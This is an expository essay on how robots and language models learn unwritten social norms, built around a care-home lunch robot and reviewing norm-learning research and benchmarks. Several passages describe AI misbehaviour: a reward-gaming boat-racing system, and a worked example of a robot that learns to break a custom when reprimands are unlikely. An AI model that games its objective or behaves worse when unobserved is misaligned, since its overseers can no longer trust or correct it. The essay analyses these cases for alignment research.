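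When the robot does notice a reprimand, it must work out what the reprimand was for. If the robot came in by the right-hand door, served a younger man first and spilled his soup, a sharp "Really!" could refer to any of the three.

Bayesian updating also compares only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose Home B's real rule is to serve whoever has lived there longest, and this resident happens to be the eldest. If the robot's list contains only "eldest first", "order of arrival" and "no norm", every lunch will raise the probability it assigns to "eldest first". The mistake will show when an older newcomer moves in and isn't served first. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the initial probabilities for a norm learner. That might add length of residence to the list, though a model will tend to suggest customs that people have written about.

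The assumption that everyone follows one set of norms fails when groups with different norms share a room. Suppose some people from Home A move into Home B and keep their arrival order at their own tables. The robot watches ten servings. The eldest person at the table eats first in all six servings at the old residents' tables, but in none of the four at the newcomers' tables. Pooling all ten gives 1.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or odds of over 200 to 1 that there is no norm, so the robot would conclude that the room has no norm when it has two. The six servings at the old residents' tables alone give odds of 47 to 1 that there is a norm. Researchers haven't settled how to detect such groups, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* lists the detection of sub-communities among its research questions.

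If several lunch robots in one home learn from each other, they could also keep up a custom that no resident has ever held. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agent to copy, the learners still converged on shared norms, many of them pointless, such as not moving while facing east.

Finally, norms change. After 100 lunches at which the eldest ate first, the robot would need to see 28 lunches at which she didn't before its odds that the norm exists returned to even. It could give recent lunches more weight, but it would then also be quicker to abandon a norm after a few slips.

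### Learning limits from demonstrations alone

Inverse constraint learning looks for constraints that would explain an expert's demonstrations, such as those of a carer who has served lunch in Home B for years. It uses neither sanctions nor a theory of how groups work. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm first plans the best course of action with no constraints. It then forbids anything in the plan that the expert never does and plans again, repeating these steps until its plan matches the demonstrations.

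In Home B, the first plan takes 10 minutes and serves whoever is nearest. The carer takes 16, so the algorithm forbids giving the first plate to the nearest resident. The next plan may start with the second nearest, which the carer doesn't do either, so the algorithm forbids that too, and continues until only the eldest can be served first. The rule the robot learns depends on how it describes the situation. If it records ages, it may learn "nobody before the eldest", but if it records only seats, it may learn "start with the chair by the piano" and fail when the eldest sits somewhere else.

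Inverse constraint learning resembles Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method in treating an inefficient detour as evidence of a rule. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. But inverse constraint learning usually relies on one expert and doesn't represent shared norms, so it can't distinguish a carer's private scruple from a rule of the house.

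It also usually assumes that the expert's reward function is known. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints would fit the same demonstrations. The carer may serve the eldest first because of a rule, or because she enjoys their conversation. If the algorithm assumes that she only wants to save time, it will interpret that enjoyment as a constraint. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes instead that nothing constrains the expert, so it would interpret the rule as something she enjoys.

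Separating the constraint from the reward makes the constraint easier to reuse. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) showed that agents with different bodies or reward functions could use the constraints its method had learned. A wheeled robot could therefore learn a limit from a human carer serving lunch and apply it when serving tea.

Demonstrations of several tasks can help to identify the constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version of the method that infers one constraint shared by several tasks. If the eldest also gets the first cup of tea and the first look at the newspaper, her lunchtime tablets are a less likely explanation for serving her first at lunch.

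The learner can also choose which demonstrations to ask for. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and proposes requesting those that would most reduce uncertainty. The lunch robot could ask the carer to serve on a day when the eldest has no tablets to take and sits at the far end of the room. If she still gets the first plate, neither the tablets nor her seat can be the reason.

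## How well current models learn unfamiliar norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner started with a list of 68 candidate rules, and inverse constraint learning usually requires the expert's reward function. The lunch robot's makers can supply neither for a home they have never seen. They would find it easier to put a general-purpose language model in the robot and let it learn the serving order as a new carer would. Two experiments from late 2026 tested whether such models can learn a norm they couldn't have read about.

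### Two hundred steps in a café

Li and colleagues set the learning stage of NormGym in a simulated café, where a newcomer shares a grid with five to nine other agents. At each step, the newcomer can move one square or wait. It earns 10 points for each part of a two-part errand, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and loses 20 each time it breaks the community's norm. Any agent can break the norm, but one that does is marked for one step with a red cross that everyone can see.

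The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary and fall into four families. Access norms limit where agents may go (for instance, everyone must leave by the left door). Procedure norms limit how or when agents move, for example by allowing moves only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag. Allocation norms share out seats, doors and space, for example by giving each shirt colour its own exit.

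The model has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at least one other agent ignores the norm so that the model can see violations. At every step the model receives a picture and a list of positions, chooses an action and writes down its current guess at the norm. It then uses its last guess in six tests, three in the café and three in a new layout such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so the model is unlikely to comply by luck. It passes a test only if it finishes the errand without breaking the norm. The table shows the percentage of café tests each model passed.

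| Model | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed more than twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so it could usually follow a norm it had failed to find. Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals, which means most of its failures were norm violations rather than unfinished errands. In new layouts it still passed 51.3 per cent of the tests, so most of what it had learned in the café carried over. Four smaller open-weight models passed between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the café tests.

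Home B's age order is an allocation norm because it decides who gets a shared resource first. Opus 5 did worst on this family of norms. Home A's queue is closer to the coordination norms, on which Opus 5 did well and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. But each family score is based on only 33 to 48 tests, and the three café tests of a norm all depend on the same guess.

Fifty people also tried the task, each with two norms from a random set of 25. Their score of 88.0 per cent is based on the best performance on each norm rather than the average, because Li and colleagues wanted to show that people can solve the scenarios. With about four people per norm, the best can be far above the average. If every attempt either succeeded or failed, with a 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88 per cent of the time. The average participant may therefore have done worse than Opus 5, or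 much better.

Conventional reinforcement learning did poorly. Li and colleagues trained a separate learner on each norm for a million steps, and the better of two designs passed 12.7 per cent of the café tests. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the learners finished nearly every errand but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the tests they only waited and never did the errand.

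### What changes a model's guess

To track learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how close each written guess was to the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and getting red crosses. Guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after another agent's violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

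NormGym marks every violation with a red cross. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred at step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Other agents then made 173 such moves, and none received a cross. The first of those moves was enough to refute the rule, but GPT-5.6 Sol kept it until step 96, when one of its own moves received a cross.

The test's design may explain part of this difference. The published prompts state in words when the newcomer has received a cross, and list the steps where that happened. A cross on anybody else appears only in the picture for that step, so the model has no later record of it unless it mentions the cross in its own reasoning. But the people who took the test saw the same kind of display, and most reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

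The final guesses also included rules that the community didn't have. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's guesses, 43 per cent were spurious and another 29 per cent only restated the task. For example, when the norm was a queue that bends to the left, Opus 5 found the queue but added rules about a route to the exit and areas to keep clear. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also accepted too many rules. Extra rules often do no harm in NormGym, which counts only violations of the real norm, but in Home B they might make the robot detour round the piano every day.

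These analyses rely on GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, although it was also one of the models tested. To check its accuracy, Li and colleagues showed 300 of its scores, with its reasons, to 30 people, who agreed with about 70 per cent of the scores.

### Practice on related norms

Li and colleagues then tried to train the skill in a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using practice questions about 33 of the norms. The model had to either choose a permitted move or judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. They tested it on the other 17 norms, using a separately trained copy for each family.

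Before training, the model passed none of the café tests. After practising both choosing moves and judging other agents, it passed 7 of the 51 tests (13.7 per cent). It passed 2.0 per cent after practising only choosing moves, and none after practising only judging other agents.

After practice, the model judged 83.6 per cent of moves correctly on norms it hadn't practised, up from 53.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But when it had to work out a norm over 200 steps, its guesses still hardly changed after it watched others. A larger model might gain more from the same practice. For now, a company can't assume that training a robot on the customs of 33 homes will make it much better at learning those of another.

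### A rule for joining the debate

In *Reading the Room*, three language models answer hard multiple-choice questions, then read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Two of them know a hidden rule about how a message must be written. The third, a newcomer running on the small model Gemma-3 4B, doesn't know it. If the newcomer's latest message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning with it, which makes its answers more accurate. If the message breaks the rule, the sanction is that the newcomer receives only the words "No response."

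Of the 48 rules, 38 adapt instructions from an existing test of instruction-following, such as including a star emoji, beginning with "Great question!" or writing exactly three paragraphs. The other ten use invented words, such as "drendal" in place of every "and". Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and then increasingly takes part.

The researchers first gave the newcomer nothing but a memory of its last ten debates. It almost never learned the rule, even when they replaced the small model with Claude Sonnet, and its answers were right less than 30 per cent of the time. They conclude that a model needs a separate component for learning norms, which they call a normative module. This module reads past debates and rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four:

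- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the transcripts and never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes down the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it.
- The Contrastive module compares accepted messages with the newcomer's failed ones.
- The Theory of Mind module also records what each of the other agents seems to believe the rule is.

All four modules did much better than memory alone, but adding a module also changes the instructions. The newcomer's own instructions encourage it to restart a discussion when others won't engage, and don't mention any norm. The modules' instructions tell them to look for a rule or to match the others' way of writing. Testing a newcomer with the same memory and one extra sentence saying that the others enforce a hidden rule would show how much of the gain comes from the instruction.

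Direct Edit did best on average, with 61 per cent of messages following the rule. The choice of model mattered even more than the choice of module. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 per cent across the modules, compared with 36 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent with Gemma but only 6 per cent with Qwen, because a wrong description of the rule spoils every later message.

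Rules that needed a single insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, were the easiest, at 61 per cent. Replacing one word with another throughout a message averaged 30 per cent, and using something an exact number of times averaged 17 per cent. Some of these failures are probably in carrying out the rule rather than learning it, since a model that has learned the rule "write 'true' exactly twice" can still miscount.

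Other failures are harder to explain by the rule's difficulty. With Qwen in the Direct Edit module, 62 per cent of messages followed the rule to begin with "gramblix", but fewer than 2 per cent followed the rule to begin with "zorbax". A robot this inconsistent could learn the serving order in one home but fail to learn an equally simple one in another.

### Norms mixed with habits

When a carer in Home B hums while serving the eldest first, the robot has to distinguish the norm of serving the eldest first from her habit of humming. *Reading the Room* tests this distinction by giving individual agents habits that nobody enforces. In one debate, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, while the habits were using a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module identified the lightning bolt, but its description of the rule also required the three habits.

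This was typical. The better a combination of module and model followed the true rule, the more it copied the habits, and many combinations copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, whose instructions draw attention to sanctions, copied somewhat less. More accurate descriptions of the rule didn't reliably reduce copying, because they usually included the habits too.

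The researchers then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and the modules about the limit, and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Copying these habits would use up much of the limit, so a sensible newcomer would skip them. According to research the study cites, preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models, both rule-following and correct answers fell by more than half across the modules. The fall was largest for the modules and models that had copied most before, which suggests that they kept copying and ran out of room for the rule and the answer.

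Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still passed every test on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the two norms that forbid using a door. In one of these, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and did not infer that the door was forbidden.

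### Why the two results differ

Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model than any of the three in the modules, only on norms it had already mastered. Being stronger may not be enough to learn unfamiliar norms, since the models that followed rules best in the debates were also the worst at copying.

A red cross in NormGym also gives a newcomer much more information than "No response." does in the debates. The cross appears on one agent immediately after one move, whereas "No response." follows a whole message, and any of its words could be the cause. The newcomer in NormGym also gets evidence that a habit isn't required without trying to, because it can walk without pausing and see that no cross appears. In the debates, a newcomer that copies everything gets a reply but never finds out which part of its message prompted it.

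The newcomer could find out which marker matters by leaving some out. If exactly one of four markers is required, two messages are enough. The newcomer first sends a message with two of the markers. A reply means the required marker is one of those two, and silence means it is one of the others. A second message with one marker from the remaining pair identifies it. *Reading the Room* calls for systems that can assess whether a response would have drawn a sanction if it had lacked a particular feature. The lunch robot could run the same kind of test by serving the eldest first without humming.

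The instructions also differ. Li and colleagues tell the model that a red cross marks a violation and that its goal is to infer the norm. Direct Edit's instructions are to make the message consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, so it is following them when it copies a star. This explanation doesn't apply to the modules that look for a rule, which also copied.

Finally, the two studies count different things. The debate researchers count every copied habit, whereas a newcomer's needless pauses don't affect NormGym's pass rate. For some norms in the NormGym check, the habit was that everybody else left by the same door, but the newcomer's errand required it to use a specified door, so copying the others would have meant failing the errand. The written guesses are the closer comparison, and their many spurious rules look rather like the debate modules' descriptions. Running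 GPT-5.6 Sol through the debates would help separate these explanations.

### Familiar norms and real forums

Both communities are much more predictable than a real household. The norm never changes, the established agents follow scripts or fixed instructions, and each violation meets the same unmistakable response. A resident of Home B who only sometimes frowns at a violation would be harder to learn from. On the other hand, models are trained on text about households where the eldest eats first, so a model might guess Home B's rule after one or two lunches. Such prior knowledge doesn't help with arbitrary norms, so these scores could understate how well a model would learn an ordinary custom.

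*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that knowing an ordinary custom isn't enough to make a model follow it. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated household and street scenes. Each scene had an everyday goal, such as crossing a road near a crossing or fetching something that belongs to another person, and a familiar norm that the instructions left out. The models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but kept the norm in only 24.7 per cent. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8 per cent.

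The models never washed a dish they had used or put back a shared object unless the prompt pointed them towards the norm. When the prompt stated the rule, they did so in 42.7 and 50.0 per cent of trials. As the hints became more explicit, fewer failures came from overlooking the norm, but more came from giving up the goal to follow the norm, or giving up the norm to reach the goal.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the kind of help they gave Gemini 3 Pro. Adding five general norms from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. A plain description of the relevant things in the scene, without any norms, raised it to 67.1 per cent. The software may have retrieved the wrong norms, as nobody separately checked whether they were relevant. Still, the lunch robot might gain more from a prompt to notice who is old and who is waiting than from a list of general norms.

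One of NormAct's eleven task types is giving priority to an elder. A robot that passed it would follow Home B's custom but break the queue in Home A. Zhao and colleagues warn that the norms in NormAct are not culturally universal. A high score would show that a model applies common customs without a reminder, which is a separate skill from finding out that a particular home has a different custom.

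In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents outside the laboratory. They compared five communities on Moltbook, an online forum whose members are AI agents, with five on Reddit that discuss similar topics, using Reddit comments mostly from before language models were common. They looked for replies that challenged an earlier comment, for instance by asking for a source. The challenged author returned to the discussion in 40.9 per cent of cases on Reddit and 1.2 per cent on Moltbook.

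The software that found the challenges made more mistakes on Moltbook, and correcting for this narrows the gap in replies but doesn't close it. The study covers only one platform over its first three weeks. Answering a critic doesn't necessarily mean an agent has learned anything, but an agent that never returns to the criticism has little chance to learn from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents or the forum were at fault by running four models through simulated challenges and varying the text each model was shown. When GPT-5.4 was shown the challenge, 40.9 per cent of its replies contained signs of repair, such as a clarification or an apology. The figure was 7.8 per cent when it was shown no text and 7.3 per cent when it was shown a non-challenging comment of the same length on a related topic. The researchers attribute much of the gap between Moltbook and Reddit to platform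 design.

With every aid removed, GPT-5.4 still showed signs of repair in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, so the forum's design doesn't explain everything. Separating the effect of the forum from that of the models would require running the same models on a forum built like Reddit. In Home B, if a resident complains to the manager after the robot has left, the robot is like an agent that never sees the challenge. The manager would have to pass the complaint on to the robot and describe what it did.

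## What follows when developers set the objective

Even if the manager of Home B passes on every complaint, the robot will change its behaviour only if its objective gives complaints some weight. People don't need anyone to arrange this for them. In rational choice theory, a utility function describes preferences a person already has, and economists infer it from her choices. If it predicts her behaviour badly, the economist made a mistake and should revise it. A developer, however, writes the robot's objective before the robot acts, so a mistake in the objective makes the robot behave badly.

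*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot with an employee. An employee has her own goals, so her employer has to give her a reason to pursue his. A robot and its designer in principle share one goal, which the designer sets. But the robot pursues that goal as stated, which may not be what the designer meant. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the system circled round the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

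People also get some of their goals from others. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that parents instil goals in their children, and that religion and morality do something similar for whole societies. But someone who grew up with Home B's custom learned it from the people who expect her to keep it, whereas the robot gets its objective from a company that has never been there.

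### Knowing a norm and caring about it

When residents stop talking to a carer who served the wrong man first, it hurts her, and she may also worry about her job. The robot isn't hurt by silence, so a sanction counts against it only if its objective includes a penalty for being sanctioned, as in NormGym. A chatbot that apologises when users criticise it does so because its training made apologies likely, which is a less direct way of registering a sanction. A robot with normative competence therefore won't necessarily comply with the norms.

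Penalising a robot for reprimands can even teach it to avoid getting caught. Suppose the robot loses 7 points for each reprimand and 1 point for each minute, and the residents of Home B reprimand 60 per cent of violations. Serving whoever is nearest saves 6 minutes and loses 4.2 points on average, so the robot does it every day, although it has learned the rule. Raising the penalty to 20 stops this for a while. But the robot may then learn that residents reprimand 90 per cent of violations when the eldest's daughter is visiting and only 20 per cent when she isn't. Predicting sanctions more accurately then leads it to break the norm more often, because the expected penalty when she is away is only 4 points, less than the 6 it saves by serving whoever is nearest.

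Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors have proposed separate measures for competence and compliance. An agent is competent if, across a range of communities, it scores nearly as well as an agent that knew each community's norms and sanctions from the start. They measure compliance by sanction regret, which is how many more punishable acts the agent commits than one that follows the norms, whether or not anyone punishes those acts. The robot that waits for the daughter to leave is highly competent but has high sanction regret.

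Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a remedy based on how people internalise norms. Adam Smith described a moral person as judging her own conduct through the eyes of an impartial spectator, and even very young children criticise people who break the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned. A designer could likewise penalise the robot for acts it predicts the community would judge wrongful, rather than for acts that draw a reprimand. The robot would then keep to Home B's custom once it was confident enough that the norm existed, whether or not the daughter was visiting.

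The designer still needs data to train that prediction. Reprimands are the most obvious evidence, but they don't cover violations that nobody noticed, and in those cases a system can be competent without complying with the norms.

### Agents that punish

In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, norms last because ordinary members of a group punish violations. Hadfield and her co-authors conclude that AI agents should help enforce norms as well as follow them. Many people behave decently in business partly because others would stop dealing with them if they didn't. If AI agents take over much of the buying and selling and ignore how their trading partners behave, that incentive weakens.

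In their main example, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer. There may be thousands of suppliers, so people can't check every choice. The retailer has told the agent to consider price, quality and whether each supplier has kept its contracts. A local official then sends a message urging the retailer to drop one supplier. It might matter whether the supplier used unfair labour practices, opposed the official's re-election or insulted a wealthy resident. Another supplier may not have paid its taxes, and the evidence could be a court ruling or many angry social media posts. A third has been delivering late and wants a new contract. It could offer a lower price, a false report to a regulator about the retailer's competitor, or a payment to the agent's own cryptocurrency wallet.

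Hadfield and her co-authors accept that even a competent agent would struggle with some of these cases, because communities disagree about them and their norms keep changing. They therefore propose new "model specification institutions" to decide what counts as a violation. Juries, citizens' assemblies or expert panels would write standards, publish examples and answer agents' questions as they came up. Democratic procedures would determine who sat on them, whereas AI developers currently pick the participants in their own consultations. A retailers' trade association could also set up such an institution to commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure.

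One objection is that current models make too many mistakes about norms. Even Claude Opus 5 accepted many spurious rules in NormGym. A robot that follows a spurious rule wastes some time, but a robot that enforces one punishes people who did nothing wrong. The punishment could also be far heavier than anyone intended. When a rumour spreads about a supplier, some human buyers leave, while others ask for its side of the story or don't care. If thousands of retailers use agents built on the same model, those agents might all react the same way, and the supplier could lose every one of those retailers in an afternoon.

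Enforcing a norm also costs the retailer money when the offender is the cheapest supplier, and the retailer may never have agreed to pay for it. People often change a norm by breaking it and finding that few others mind, which would be harder if every machine enforced it.

These objections are weaker when an agent merely declines to take part in a violation. Under the theory, this is still punishment, because it leaves the violator worse off. But if the lunch robot misreads the situation and won't hand a plate to a man who has pushed in, a carer can give him one. The mistake is much harder to undo if the robot reports him to the manager or serves him last for a week. Until models get better at distinguishing norms from habits, it seems sensible to limit them to refusals that a person can quickly reverse.

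### Contracts with gaps

No developer could list every case like these in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the problem with writing a contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, and economists and lawyers have long recognised that people can rarely write one. A promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas. Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts apply to reward functions too:

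| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of everything | The parties overlook a possible event | The designer overlooks a side effect |
| Detail is expensive | Lawyers would have to draft more terms | Engineers would have to build more terms |
| Some terms wouldn't work | A court couldn't verify what happened | No known method can learn the reward |
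| More information will come later | The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| Somebody else can decide better | A court fills the gap after a dispute | A third party supplies the missing reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which can produce too many outputs for anyone to assign a reward to each one in advance.

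People cope with gaps in a contract by relying on shared norms. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because nothing in its reward function concerns vases. A person working under a contract with the same terms would walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, her employer might charge her for the damage, others would think badly of her, and she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. These terms also protect her, since she can assume she won't have to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

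A designer can't make a robot that moves boxes behave well just by adding a penalty for broken vases. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody will care about a vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want the robot to be able to work out what the community would punish, whatever its norms are, and to count that against an action.

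Shared norms also have gaps. If two residents of Home B were born on the same day, the age rule doesn't settle who eats first, and the carers may never have had to decide. People take such questions to someone with the authority to answer them, and a robot would need to do the same.

Contract theory also offers an easier fix. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strongly rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest. It may therefore be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to pupils' test scores. The robot's makers could apply this by rewarding speed less. If any lunch finished within 20 minutes gets the same score, then serving the nearest resident first, serving by arrival and serving by age all tie on an ordinary day. Even a very small weight on the custom then decides the serving order, and the company no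 longer has to find out how many minutes the custom is worth.

### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled mathematically what happens when a robot keeps optimising an incomplete objective. People value L attributes of the world, and increasing any of them uses up a shared, limited resource. The robot's objective covers only J of these attributes, with J smaller than L, and the robot reallocates resources step by step to raise its score.

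They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its objective rewards.

Their example is a website that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and their utility is

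U = A + B + C + D, subject to A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers reward the system only for A and B. Suppose A and B start at 1 and C and D at 7, so that U is 16. Moving resources towards A and B raises U at first, and U can reach its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the system keeps moving resources until, if C and D can't fall below 0, A and B are at about 7.1 and C and D are at 0. U is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

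The paper's main theorem is more general. Under two conditions, full optimisation of the incomplete objective will eventually push people's true utility to or below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the designer included and whichever algorithm the robot uses. The first condition is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough for its loss to outweigh everything the robot gains.

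The second condition limits what the theorem implies for the lunch robot. At worst, the robot can break Home B's custom at every meal, which is bad but not unlimited. The result about final states is more relevant, because it predicts that a robot rewarded only for speed will break the order whenever that saves time. It also assumes that keeping the norm uses something the robot needs. If the left-hand door is as quick as the right-hand one, optimisation gives the robot no reason either to break or to keep the door rule.

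One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is for the robot to leave all the omitted attributes as they are. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, but the robot would have to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed, such as an unwritten serving order.

The other remedy is to let a person revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this fails, because the robot could do great damage for a tiny gain before the first revision, so the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Revision works better if the robot never wastes resources and its objective always covers whatever people would currently gain most from improving. Small steps by the robot then make people better off, provided somebody revises the objective before the robot has gone too far and the robot doesn't interfere with the revision. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible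 outcome in the model.

A manager who sees lunch every day can revise an objective more often than a company with thousands of customers. He still has to notice what is getting worse, and residents who feel slighted may not tell him.

### Who pays for a broken custom

A developer may also know that its product breaks local norms and decide to do nothing. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because it doesn't do what he wanted. If he finds out and carries on, the same system has failed at social alignment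 instead.

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system. For the lunch robot, that covers two organisations, the company and the home, but not the residents. The robot could therefore satisfy the company but not the home's manager, or satisfy both and still offend the residents.

Economists use the word "externality" for harm to people who didn't agree to it and get nothing in return. Suppose it would cost the company £200 to learn one home's customs, and the residents would think £500 a fair price for having them respected. If the company doesn't learn them, one home in a hundred will cancel a contract worth £5,000, so the company expects to lose only £50 per home. It will save the £200, even though learning the customs would be worth more than it costs. The residents can't easily change this by taking their money elsewhere, because they didn't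 choose the robot.

The developer's staff may care about the residents anyway, and Korinek and Balwit think that informal norms among developers influence what companies build. But social pressure reaches a corporation only through the people who work for it or buy from it. Korinek and Balwit therefore also want formal rules, including some that apply directly to AI systems as well as to their operators. They note that a lending algorithm is easier to check for bias than many individual loan officers.

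That approach suits bias better than Home B's serving order, because a regulator cannot check whether a robot follows an unwritten rule. A law could instead require developers to give each home a way to state its customs. Korinek and Balwit also propose impact assessments for AI systems, modelled on the environmental assessments that governments require for new motorways. Such an assessment might at least make the company ask residents what the robot has changed.

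### The same default everywhere

A carer who doesn't know the custom breaks it in one home until somebody tells her. If the company installs one serving order in 10,000 homes and it conflicts with the custom in 30 per cent of them, the robots will break the custom at about 1.1 million lunches a year. A correction in one home doesn't change the robots in the others unless the company collects corrections and acts on them. Scale can also help, because the company can send an improved version to every home overnight.

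A default used everywhere might also change the norms themselves. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it. If a robot serves every lunch in order of arrival, the residents of Home B will stop seeing anyone serve the eldest first, and their expectations may fade without anybody deciding to drop the custom. This is only a prediction from the theory, but if it is right, one developer's default would push thousands of communities towards the same custom, whereas a few carers who don't know the local custom could not have that effect.

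### Asking the public

Some developers have responded by asking the public what objectives their models should have. The best-documented trial is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could then add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

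One of the statements they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. But some members of the public evidently wanted an AI system that helps enforce rules.

Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement s a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

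Multiplying the probabilities favours statements that both groups accept. If the groups are the same size, a statement with 60 per cent support in each scores 0.36, while one with 90 per cent in the first and 30 per cent in the second scores 0.27, although both have the same total number of supporters. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution at the time. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

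They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and raters' scores for helpfulness did not differ significantly. The harm ratings differed by a barely significant margin, but the paper labels that score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. The public's model also matched American political opinions slightly less well across the spectrum, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often.

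The trial shows that a developer can replace its own principles with the public's without making the model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

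*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score was meant to prevent that, and it does protect minorities large and distinctive enough for the software to treat as a group. But fifty people with an unusual custom would still lose every vote if they were spread across two groups of several hundred.

Selecting statements that everyone accepts will also leave out customs that differ between communities. The lowest-scoring statement included scored 0.723, which requires about 85 per cent support in both groups. If 95 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other favoured serving the eldest first, that rule would score 0.095. The method can help a developer choose good defaults, but the robot can't use it to work out who eats first in Home B.

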